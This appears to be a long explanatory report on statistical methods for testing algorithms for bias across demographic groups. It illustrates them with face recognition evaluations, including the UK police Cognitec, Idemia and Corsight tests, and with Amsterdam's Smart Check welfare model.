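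The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 groups, a gap would count as significant only if its p-value were 0.00125 or lower, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. This stricter threshold makes real gaps harder to detect, so keeping 80% power to distinguish 5% from 8% would require about 2,200 people per group, roughly twice as many as before.

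The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups that the tester flags. At a limit of 5%, it works as follows:

1. Rank the 40 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare each one with its own threshold, which is its rank divided by 40 and multiplied by 0.05. The thresholds are 0.00125, 0.0025, 0.00375, 0.005 and so on.
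3. Find the last p-value that is at or below its threshold.
4. Flag that group and every group ranked before it.

Suppose the smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.0039, 0.0049, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04, and the rest are above 0.05. The tester would flag seven groups without a correction, two with Bonferroni and four with Benjamini-Hochberg. The third p-value is just above its own Benjamini-Hochberg threshold, but the procedure still flags that group because the fourth p-value is below its threshold.

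### Why finding no difference does not show equality

A test that finds no significant gap may have been too small. The hiring model, for example, recommended 7 of 10 qualified women and 9 of 10 qualified men. The difference is not significant, but its 95% interval runs from 14 points in the women's favour to 54 points in the men's. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) used data with a planted gap of 15 points. The test confirmed the gap in about 95% of runs when the affected group had 120 people, but in only about 9% when it had 5. The British claim that police face recognition showed "no statistically significant bias" therefore means little without the number of people tested.

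Significance tests have the opposite problem in very large samples, where they detect gaps too small to matter. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends an equivalence test, which avoids both problems. This test applies the stricter rule from the hiring requirement above, that the data must prove the gap is within the tolerance. The tester calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap and passes the model if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, so a model whose true gap equals the tolerance has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

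The number of people needed to pass such a test depends heavily on how close the true gap is to the limit. With a tolerance of 3 points:

| True error rates | People per group for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | about 900 |
| 5% and 6% | about 1,600 |
| 5% and 7% | about 7,000 |

The hiring requirement's limit of 5 points for each job takes a very large sample to test. Even if the model missed exactly 20% of both sexes, the employer would need about 790 women and 790 men who had done well in a single job to have an 80% chance of proving that the model met the limit. Few employers have that many, so most would have to accept a wider tolerance or pool similar jobs, despite the risks of pooling.

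In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) applied this kind of test to their own company's product, which recommends whether an American health insurer should approve a treatment or send the request to a human reviewer. They compared its recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases and set a tolerance of 5 points in either direction. An interval inside that band counted as equivalence, one entirely outside it as a meaningful gap, and anything else as inconclusive. The comparisons covered sex, age, race and a rough measure of income, and most fell inside the band. The result for race was inconclusive, even though the team had merged all non-white patients into one group.

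Selvaraj and colleagues were right to report the result for race as inconclusive, when a plain significance test would have made it easy to report "no difference". Their choice of measure is less convincing, because they counted wrong approvals and needless referrals together as errors. If the product wrongly approved more requests from one group and needlessly referred more from another, the two groups' error totals could still match.

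When an interval contains the pass mark, the verdict may also change if the audit is rerun with different numerical settings. *Same Model, Different People* repeated audits of the same models, changing only numerical settings of the computation. Of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval contained the pass mark, 6 changed, while none of the 43 whose interval excluded it did. The split was made after the results were known, and the verdicts shared some records, so the exact proportions matter little.

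#### The rule of three

Even if a model makes no errors on a group in testing, its true error rate for that group may be well above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of getting n independent cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Zero errors in 300 trials are thus compatible with a true rate of about 1%. Checking a safety requirement that no group's error rate exceed 0.1% would take about 3,000 error-free trials per group. The rule is too rough for very small groups, but the exact formula still works. If a model makes no errors on six people, its true error rate for their group could be as high as 39%.

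### Groups too small to measure

Real test sets can contain groups as small as six people. Herlihy and colleagues worked with a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 were women. Of these women, 620 were over 80, and only 6 of those were Hispanic. Dividing the patients by race, sex and age produced 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 people. Testers usually leave such groups out or merge them into a category such as "other", which can combine people the model treats quite differently.

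Statisticians can instead borrow information from related groups. A method called empirical Bayes pulls each group's measured rate towards the overall average:

estimate = average + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (measured rate − average)

Here τ² is how much true error rates vary between groups, and σ² is how much this group's measured rate varies by chance. Smaller groups have a larger σ². Suppose the average error rate is 10%, true rates typically differ from it by 5 points, and the model errs on half the people in some group. If the group has 600 people, the estimate is 48%, close to the measured 50%, but if it has 6 people, the estimate is only 16%.

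Herlihy and colleagues' structured regression is more specific about which groups to borrow from. It predicts each group's rate from a sum of terms: one for being Hispanic, one for being a woman, one for being over 80 and so on, plus an extra term for each exact combination. It can also include other facts about the group, such as how often its members had been in hospital the year before. The fitting procedure looks for the weights that minimise

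Σ (predicted rate − measured rate)² / σ² + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the weights)

Dividing by σ² makes large groups count for more. The second part penalises large weights, so the extra term for older Hispanic women stays at zero unless the data strongly support it. The method returns the measured rates unchanged when λ is zero and gives every group the same rate when λ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues choose the value in between that best predicts data left out of the fit.

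A test of structured regression used 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, so that each group's true rate was known, and drew 20 samples of 5,000 from them. For six measures, including false negative rates, structured regression was much more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Empirical Bayes was about as accurate as structured regression. Structured regression also made confidence intervals up to 20% narrower while keeping them reliable.

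Making the interval 20% narrower is still a small gain for a group of six patients. An interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so this is equivalent to having 56% more people, or about nine patients instead of six. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable differences in false negative rates between groups, but they warn that the intervals were too wide for this to be evidence of equal performance.

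Borrowing data from other groups makes estimates more accurate on average, because most extreme results in small groups are due to chance, but it also makes a small group that the model really does treat badly look more ordinary than it is. A tester can use the adjusted rates to decide where to collect more data, but should not pass a group based on its adjusted rate alone.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes choosing the test according to the size of the group. It uses a standard test of selection rates for large groups. For small groups, it uses a Bayesian test, which simulates many sets of true rates that could have produced the data and counts how many show a gap. This measures the uncertainty in a small sample but cannot reduce it. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* advises testers to report a group as unresolved if its sample is too small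 to confirm a gap. If they suspect harm, they can look for other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how the organisation makes its decisions.

### Certifying a model and flagging groups

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) certify a group as acceptable only if the data rule out a gap larger than the tolerance, and flag it as a problem only if the data rule out a gap within the tolerance. If the test includes too few people from a group, the auditor can do neither.

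They regard a false certificate as worse than a false flag, so they set a stricter error limit for certificates. For flags, they use Benjamini-Hochberg, typically allowing 10% of the flags to be false. For certificates, they limit the chance that even one is false across all groups. They calculate the margin this requires with the bootstrap, drawing hundreds of new samples of the same size from the test data, with replacement. In each sample, they record the largest deviation of any group from its original result, after scaling the deviations so that tiny groups don't dominate. If the limit is 10%, the margin is the value that this largest deviation exceeds in only 10% of samples. This method accounts for overlap between groups, such as women and women under 25, so it needs less data than Bonferroni.

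Certifying groups still takes a lot of data. In one experiment on artificial data, where the groups were ranges of a single input, the method certified 14.5% of the groups it should have when the test had 100 cases in total, and 71% when it had 1,600. The error limit also holds only in large samples. When every group was exactly at the tolerance and the limit was 10%, the method issued at least one false certificate in 17% of trials with 400 cases and in 9.5% of trials with 1,600.

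Cherian and Candès then applied both procedures to COMPAS, using ProPublica's data on 6,781 defendants. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was at least 5 points above average. These included young Black defendants, as expected, but also nearly every group under 25, regardless of race. They also examined precision, the share of high-risk labels that were correct, which the maker of COMPAS had cited in its defense. They certified that precision was at least 1.87 points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. But they flagged women, particularly white women under 25, because precision for them was at least 5 points below average. Comparing only Black and white defendants would have missed the problems for young people and for women.

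Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) use the word "certify" in a much weaker sense in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*. Their newer method calculates how unequally the people in the test data would have to be weighted for the gaps to disappear. If the weights would have to be very unequal, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gaps. The method needs no resampling, and in simulations it was faster and more reliable than a basic version of Cherian and Candès's bootstrap. With two groups and 2,000 cases, regions meant to contain the true gaps 95% of the time did so 94.8% of the time, compared with 90% for the bootstrap. With ten groups and 4,000 cases, the simulations took 28 minutes, compared with 50 for the bootstrap, and a simplified version took about two seconds.

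However, Tang and colleagues certify a model as fair whenever the data fail to prove that a gap exists. A company could therefore get a certificate most easily by testing very few people. Their method for flagging groups doesn't have this flaw, since it requires evidence that a gap exceeds a tolerance and then applies Benjamini-Hochberg. On COMPAS, with a tolerance of 1 point, it flagged Black men under 25 for having higher precision than white defendants, and women under 25 and white defendants over 45 for having lower precision than average. (The paper's abstract describes the first result as a higher "positive prediction rate", which would normally mean that COMPAS labelled more of them high-risk. The analysis measured how often the label was right.)

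### When nobody recorded who belongs to which group

All these methods assume that the tester knows each person's group. The most direct way to find out is to ask, but some people will decline, and they may differ from those who answer. Suppose 700 of 1,000 Black applicants state their race, and the model errs on 5% of them and on 15% of the 300 who don't. The true error rate for Black applicants is 8%, but the tester measures 5%. The tester can compare the model's error rate on everyone who answered with its rate on everyone who didn't, since this doesn't require knowing anyone's race. If the two rates differ, the missing answers could be distorting the result.

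Selvaraj and colleagues took patients' traits from their medical notes and excluded patients from any comparison involving a trait their notes didn't mention. This avoids guessing, but the result applies only to patients whose doctors recorded the trait.

American lenders usually guess applicants' race from their surnames and addresses. Their method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose 70% of people with a certain surname are Black and 30% are white, and an applicant with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black people and 4 in 10,000 of its white people. The odds that the applicant is Black are 0.7 × 1 to 0.3 × 4, so the probability is 0.7/1.9, or about 37%. The lender can put each applicant in the most likely group or count them partly in each group, in proportion to these probabilities.

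Wrong guesses about people's groups usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. Of the people the lender classes as Black, 20% are actually white, and of those it classes as white, 5% are actually Black. If these mistakes are unrelated to approval, the measured approval rates will be 64% and 79%. The ratio rises to 0.81, so the lender appears to pass the four-fifths rule when it actually fails. The measured gap also shrinks from 20 to 15 percentage points, so a tester needs roughly 1.8 times as many people to detect it.

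If the lender knows how often its guesses are wrong, for example from mortgage applicants who reported their race, it can correct for this by dividing the gap by 0.75. But the mistakes may well be related to whether applicants are approved. The method is more likely to class Black people as white if they live in mostly white neighbourhoods. If those applicants are also richer than average, the people left in the "Black" group will be poorer than Black applicants as a whole, and the measured gap could be too large.

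Lenders have legal reasons to prefer guessing people's demographics to collecting the data. Black and colleagues note that American credit law requires a lender to test for discrimination once it collects demographic data, which may help explain why lenders are wary of collecting it. One lawyer they interviewed said that testing without a legal mandate could add to a company's legal risk.

Privacy law is the obstacle in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation forbids organisations to process data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Organisations that rely on consent again face the problem of people who decline. Guessing people's traits doesn't avoid the law, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the law also protects data which reveal a sensitive trait indirectly. The exception for detecting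 bias that the EU added to its AI Act in 2026 lets organisations process such data, within the limits described earlier.

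## What has testing by group found in face recognition?

Face recognition is unusually well suited to testing by group because the tester can know the right answers. Someone who photographs the volunteers knows whether any two pictures show the same person, and so whether the system should match them.

### From Gender Shades to NIST

The best-known early study tested a related and simpler task, guessing a person's sex from a photograph. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru needed new pictures, because roughly 80% or more of the people in two widely used face sets had lighter skin. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, a set fairly well balanced by sex and skin type, and ran them through three commercial products. These are the shares each product got wrong:

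| Product | All faces | Lighter-skinned men | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned women, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |

The last column comes from *Actionable Auditing* (2019), in which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test after the companies had released new versions. Amazon and Kairos, which were only in the second test, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. Publicity therefore seems to have prompted the first three companies' improvement, though they also knew by then what kind of faces the test contained. IBM had run a similar test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured.

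The US standards institute NIST compared groups on recognition itself in *Demographic Effects* (2019), for which Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms on 18 million photographs of 8 million people. False negative rates differed only modestly between groups, but false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to 100 and were generally highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia. However, several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, and a few algorithms that search databases, including one from the French company Idemia, showed no detectable gap in false positives.

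NIST has since made this an ongoing evaluation. For each algorithm that developers submit, it publishes false match rates by sex, age and region of birth, along with the ratio to the geometric mean that Grother proposed. A buyer can look up the gaps between groups for a specific product, which is more useful than a general conclusion about face recognition.

### Testing a system the police already used

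British police forces search about 19 million custody photographs, taken when people are detained, to identify suspects in other images. They run around 25,000 searches a month with software from the German company Cognitec, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, added face search to the Police National Database in 2013 and commissioned the test in the winter of 2023. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested a system that officers had already used, in some version, for a decade.

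In a search, an officer submits an image of an unknown person. The software gives every stored photograph a similarity score and lists the best candidates that score above a threshold. NPL measured two rates:

- The true positive identification rate is the share of searches that return the right person, when that person is in the database.
- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches that return anyone at all, when the person is not in the database.

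The test set in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), contains 3,914 photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. Of the volunteers, 168 were white, 111 were Black, 98 were Asian, and 24 were of mixed or other ethnicity. The pictures included imitation custody photographs, selfies, smartphone pictures like those an officer might take, and ordinary camera shots. To make a database, NPL added about 180,000 real custody photographs, 30,000 for each combination of three ethnic groups and two sexes. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who had a picture in the database and 3,914 for volunteers who did not.

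Without a threshold, Cognitec's software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. Average accuracy was thus almost perfect for every group. With a threshold of 0.80 or lower, however, large gaps appeared in searches for people who weren't in the database:

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
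| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

NPL tested the differences at 0.80 for significance, using Welch's t-test for two groups and analysis of variance for three or more. The differences by ethnicity and between Black women and Black men were significant (p below 0.001 for both). The differences by age (p = 0.005) and by sex (3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, p = 0.025) were also significant. NPL did not correct for multiple comparisons. With a Bonferroni correction for the six main ones, the difference by sex would no longer be significant, but the other three would.

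The standard errors are about twice what 3,914 independent searches would give, so the tests appear to treat each volunteer as one case, as they should. The sample then has only 60 Black women, and the 95% interval for their false-positive rate runs from about 5% to 15%. The white rate is even less precise relative to its size. Its standard error equals the rate itself, which happens when one person accounts for all the group's false positives. Ratios such as "100 times higher" therefore depend on one volunteer, although the gap of several percentage points is not in doubt.

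### What the threshold does to the gap

At a threshold of 0.70, more than half of the searches for Black volunteers return an innocent person. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 widens the gap between the rates for Black and white volunteers from about 5 percentage points to 39, but reduces the ratio between them from more than 100 to 4.4. A requirement written as a ratio would therefore favour the lower threshold.

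Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminates false positives but creates a gap between groups in missed matches. The software fails to find 13.1% of Black volunteers, 8.7% of white ones and 2.1% of Asian ones, and all three differences are significant. Black men, who had few false positives, now have the highest miss rate, at 17%. Of the five thresholds, only 0.85 keeps every measured gap between groups within a tolerance of 5 percentage points for both kinds of error.

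That wouldn't make a threshold of 0.85 safe for the police, because their database is about 100 times larger than NPL's and each extra photograph is another chance of a false match. NPL's rule of thumb, which it applied to another system, is that the false positive rate grows in proportion to database size while the rate is small. If the rule held here, the overall rate of 0.2% at 0.85 would become something like 20%.

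The gap in false positive rates could be larger or smaller in real use than in the test. False candidates mostly belong to the same group as the person in the submitted image, and NPL's test database held the same number of photographs of each group. If custody photographs are in proportion to the arrest figures in the report, the real database holds nearly 70 pictures of white men for every picture of a Black woman. White men's false positive rate would then rise much more than Black women's. The balanced test measures how easily the software confuses people within each group, but it can't predict how often a real search goes wrong.

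It also matters who suffers from a false positive. The unknown person in the submitted image usually isn't affected, but someone whose photograph is in the database may become a suspect. NPL calculated whose pictures would come up first at a threshold of 0.70 if the people searched for matched recent arrests:

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
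| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

When NPL instead assumed equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the wrong top candidates. NPL concluded that the mix of people searched for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. That is true of the totals, but Black women's share of wrong candidates would still be about nine times their share of arrests.

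### The same volunteers in two other systems

NPL used the same 401 volunteers to test two more products. Idemia's algorithm is meant to replace Cognitec's, and the Home Office had it tested before putting it into use. Corsight, an Israeli company, makes live recognition software, which compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist. Police had already used it in some deployments. (The three products score similarity on different scales, so their thresholds aren't comparable.)

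| | Cognitec | Idemia | Corsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Searching custody photographs | The same, in a new national service | Spotting wanted people in the street |
| Status when tested | In use | Not yet in use | In some use |
| Searches for people in the database | 3,513 photographs | 3,513 photographs | 3,988 walks past cameras |
| A threshold with no false positives | 0.90 | 3,500 | 63 |
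| Right person found at that threshold | 91.9% | 100% | 83.1% |

In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the lowest score for two pictures of the same person was 3,981, and the highest for pictures of two different people was 3,051. Any threshold between those scores gives no errors for any group, which is the best result possible in this test.

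Gaps reappeared in Idemia's results when NPL moved the threshold outside that range, but they were smaller than Cognitec's. At a threshold of 2,212, where 2.0% of searches produced a false positive, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women. Cognitec's rates were 9.9% and 0.1% at its most similar setting. At a threshold of 2,010, Idemia's rates were 6.6% for Black volunteers and 3.5% for white volunteers, a difference that NPL reported as not significant (p = 0.088). An equivalence test with a tolerance of 5 points would have been inconclusive, because the 90% interval for that gap runs from 0.4 to 5.8 points. At a very strict threshold of 7,727, Idemia's software missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men, a significant difference.

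Zero errors on 60 Black women is limited evidence, because by the rule of three, up to about 5% of Black women could still get a false match on photographs like these. NPL also found the error-free range on the same pictures it used to measure the errors, but the range is wide enough that this probably matters little.

A greater concern with the results for both Idemia and Cognitec is image quality. The test faces were in focus, with the eyes about 200 pixels apart, while police typically search with images from CCTV, doorbells, dashcams and social media. NPL warns that the threshold may need adjusting for image quality. No published result gives error rates by group for poor-quality images.

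#### Corsight and the seven false alerts

The Corsight test was more realistic. In the summer of 2022, volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, usually ten times each, among crowds of shoppers. NPL later ran the recorded video through Corsight's software with a watchlist of about 180,000 photographs. At a threshold of 55, which police had used, the software recognised 89% of volunteers on the watchlist and raised seven false alerts for volunteers who weren't on the list.

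The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) rates the software as equitable at this threshold because the differences between groups were not significant. However, there were only seven alerts, which NPL acknowledges were too few to reveal a difference. The alerts came from three volunteers, none of them white, and the published rates imply that five concerned one Black woman. "Unresolved" would therefore have been a better verdict than "equitable".

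At a threshold of 50 there were 21 false alerts from ten people, and the differences between groups became statistically significant. NPL then considered whether they mattered in practice. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, advises that false alerts should usually affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 people. Black women had the highest rate, 2.67%. Because real watchlists are shorter than the one tested, NPL divided this rate by 10 to estimate the rate for a list of 18,000 photographs. The result was about 1 in 375, and NPL rated the software not equitable. For a list of 1,800, the estimate is about 1 in 3,700, which meets the College's guideline with the same software and threshold.

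This second criterion is close to the minimum-performance requirement described earlier, and it improves on testing only for significance. However, NPL applies it only after finding a significant difference. At a threshold of 55 with 18,000 photographs on the watchlist, the estimate for Black women is about 1 in 1,200, barely within the advised limit. Its standard error is as large as the estimate itself.

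Corsight's software recognised Black men most often (94%) and white men least often (86%), but this may reflect where they were tested. The software worked best at Piccadilly Circus on 28 July, when more of the Black volunteers took part than on other days. The recognition rate varied from 84% to 93% between days, slightly more than between groups. Sending equal numbers from each group past every camera would have separated the effect of group from the effect of location.

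### The threshold that police chiefs raised and lowered again

Wilding and Boffey describe internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. Police chiefs learned in September 2024, more than a year before the public did, that Cognitec's software more often suggested wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. It reversed the order the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

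Those two figures don't show how many useful leads the police lost. On NPL's photographs, raising the threshold all the way from 0.70 to 0.90 loses only about 8% of the correct matches, whereas the police lost three quarters of the searches that had produced a candidate. Most of the lost candidates may have been the wrong people, or real images may be so much poorer than NPL's that correct matches also score low. To find out, the police would have to count how many candidates at each threshold turned out to be the right person, and the documents that Wilding and Boffey quote don't include that count.

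The Home Office and the council refused to tell the reporters which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office's summary gives the chance of finding the right person as over 99% at "the operational setting used by police". In NPL's results, the rate is 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85, so the setting is probably 0.80 or lower. The gaps in false positives are large throughout that range, though the Home Office describes them as affecting some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

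When it published the results on 4 December 2025, the Home Office said that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every potential match and that officers must look for other evidence before acting. The police had reissued their training and guidance. The Home Office had also bought Idemia's algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the new service's settings will be based partly on NPL's results, and how equally it performs will be monitored in use.

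The data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police but had only just heard of the bias. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called this disappointing and asked for urgent clarification. Wilding and Boffey write that forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned because of a false match.

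### The inspectors' findings and the planned duty to test

The inspectorate's report of November 2026 casts doubt on the human checks. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, lists the main findings. Some investigators didn't know that a match is a lead, not evidence. Some made too few other enquiries before acting on a match, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. Users also submitted images that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. NPL had deliberately left human checks out of its tests, so nobody has measured how much of this gap the checks remove.

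A week earlier, the government had announced plans for legislation requiring any technology used by law enforcement to undergo rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). A legal code of practice would set standards, and a new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) extends the planned framework to other public bodies.

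The announcement doesn't state how large a gap would be too large, how many people a test must include, or whether forces may change the threshold afterwards. The last point matters most because in 2024 the police already had a test result and returned to the old threshold anyway. A duty to test an algorithm would not have prevented this unless the police also had to use it only at settings that had passed.

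The announcement also describes the new algorithm for searching custody photographs as "without bias". NPL found only that the algorithm made no errors within one range of thresholds, when tested with clear photographs and a database of 180,000. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to begin operational testing early in 2026. It now expects to make the algorithm available to police forces in 2027.

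These plans are not yet law. William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics, welcomed them on 17 November in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asked who would decide whether a technology works acceptably, how national standards would emerge, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. He expects the details in a Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament.

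## Can a model pass its tests and still discriminate in use?

British police returned to the old threshold even though a test had shown bias. The owners of a model that passes its test don't get that warning. A welfare model in Amsterdam and the hiring models of the American company pymetrics passed bias tests before people relied on them, and in both cases outsiders later obtained figures from real use.

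### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. The city built Smart Check to take over the caseworker's initial review. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share that found a real problem, and no bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, got Smart Check's code through a records request. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the city ran the reporters' tests itself and returned totals for each group.

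The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, age and nationality. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

The city's requirement was that wrongly flagged people make up the same share of every group. The denominator is the whole group, including people who did need investigating, so this is not the false positive rate. For the first version of the model, Lighthouse Reports gives these figures:

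| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the last measure, the model looks worse for Dutch applicants. The city rejected that measure because it thought the measure was mostly about efficiency, and chose its own because of the harm needless investigations do.

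The city's measure is more practical because investigators only have to check the people the model flags. A false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the unflagged people had nothing wrong. But the city's measure depends on how many people in each group need investigating, which the table implies is 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants. If the city had adjusted the model to meet its requirement exactly, wrongly flagging 13.7% of all applicants in each group, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch one.

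#### Three sets of data

The training cases came from people already selected for investigation, and more than half were labelled "investigation worthy". The table above probably describes similar cases, because its implied rates of 47% and 60% are so high. The city then tried the model on real applications in two stages, a pre-pilot without consequences for applicants and a live pilot.

| Stage | Model | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
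|---|---|---|
| Pre-pilot, on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 | First | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30%; non-Western nationals, almost twice as likely; men, by 14% |
| Tests before the pilot | Reweighted | Western and non-Western nationals almost equal |
| Pilot, on nearly 1,600 applications in 2023 | Reweighted | Women, by 22%; Dutch applicants more than non-Dutch |

In the pre-pilot, investigators re-examined the applications that the model flagged, and the first model clearly failed. The city also measured its own caseworkers' errors, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

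To repair the model, the city reweighted the training data, counting some past cases more heavily than others. The usual version of this technique uses weights that make nationality and outcome unrelated in the training set. Suppose 20 of 50 Western applicants and 30 of 50 non-Western applicants needed investigating. Each of those Western cases then counts as 25/20, or 1.25 cases, and each of those non-Western cases as 25/30, or 0.83. Cases that didn't need investigating get the reverse, 0.83 for Western applicants and 1.25 for non-Western ones. In the weighted data, 50% of each group needs investigating, so features that stand in for nationality are less useful for predicting the outcome.

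Reweighting nearly closed the nationality gap in the city's tests. In *Researchworthiness*, a public entry about the model in the Algorithm Register, the city wrote that Smart Check treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. But the city had corrected only for nationality and had never checked for bias against parents. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and that reweighting widened this gap.

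The city then ran a pilot that could lead to real investigations. The nationality gap reversed, women fared worse than men, and the model flagged more people than the city had hoped but was no more reliable than caseworkers at finding problems. The city official responsible stopped the project in November 2023, after it had cost roughly €500,000.

#### Why did the gaps reverse?

Nobody has established the cause of the difference, and chance may account for part of it. Lighthouse Reports gives no significance tests. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 10% of everyone, a 22% difference would mean it wrongly flagged 11% of women and 9% of men. Chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of everyone, the same 22% difference would be just about statistically significant.

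The best-supported explanation for the surplus of flags is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was tested on or learned from and the data it meets in use. Caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants, while over half of the training cases were positive. Suppose 7% is also the share who truly need investigating, and that half of the training cases did. A score can then be corrected by multiplying its odds:

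real odds = [score / (1 − score)] × [0.07 / 0.93]

An applicant at the threshold of 0.56 has odds of 1.27 according to the model but only 0.096 after the correction, a probability of about 9%. The city was thus investigating people who were very unlikely to have done anything wrong. Lighthouse Reports points out that raising the threshold would have fixed this, but it is hard to see why a low threshold would reverse the nationality gap.

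The city chose its weights to balance nationality among people already under suspicion, so the reweighting may well have overcorrected among ordinary applicants.

Biased labels are another possible explanation. The city admitted that "investigation worthy" was open to interpretation, and in the pilot investigators judged which flags were mistakes. If they found fault more readily with non-Dutch applicants, they would have recorded some wrong flags as correct, and the non-Dutch error share would look too small. The pilot and the caseworkers' own record both showed more recorded mistakes for women and Dutch nationals, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

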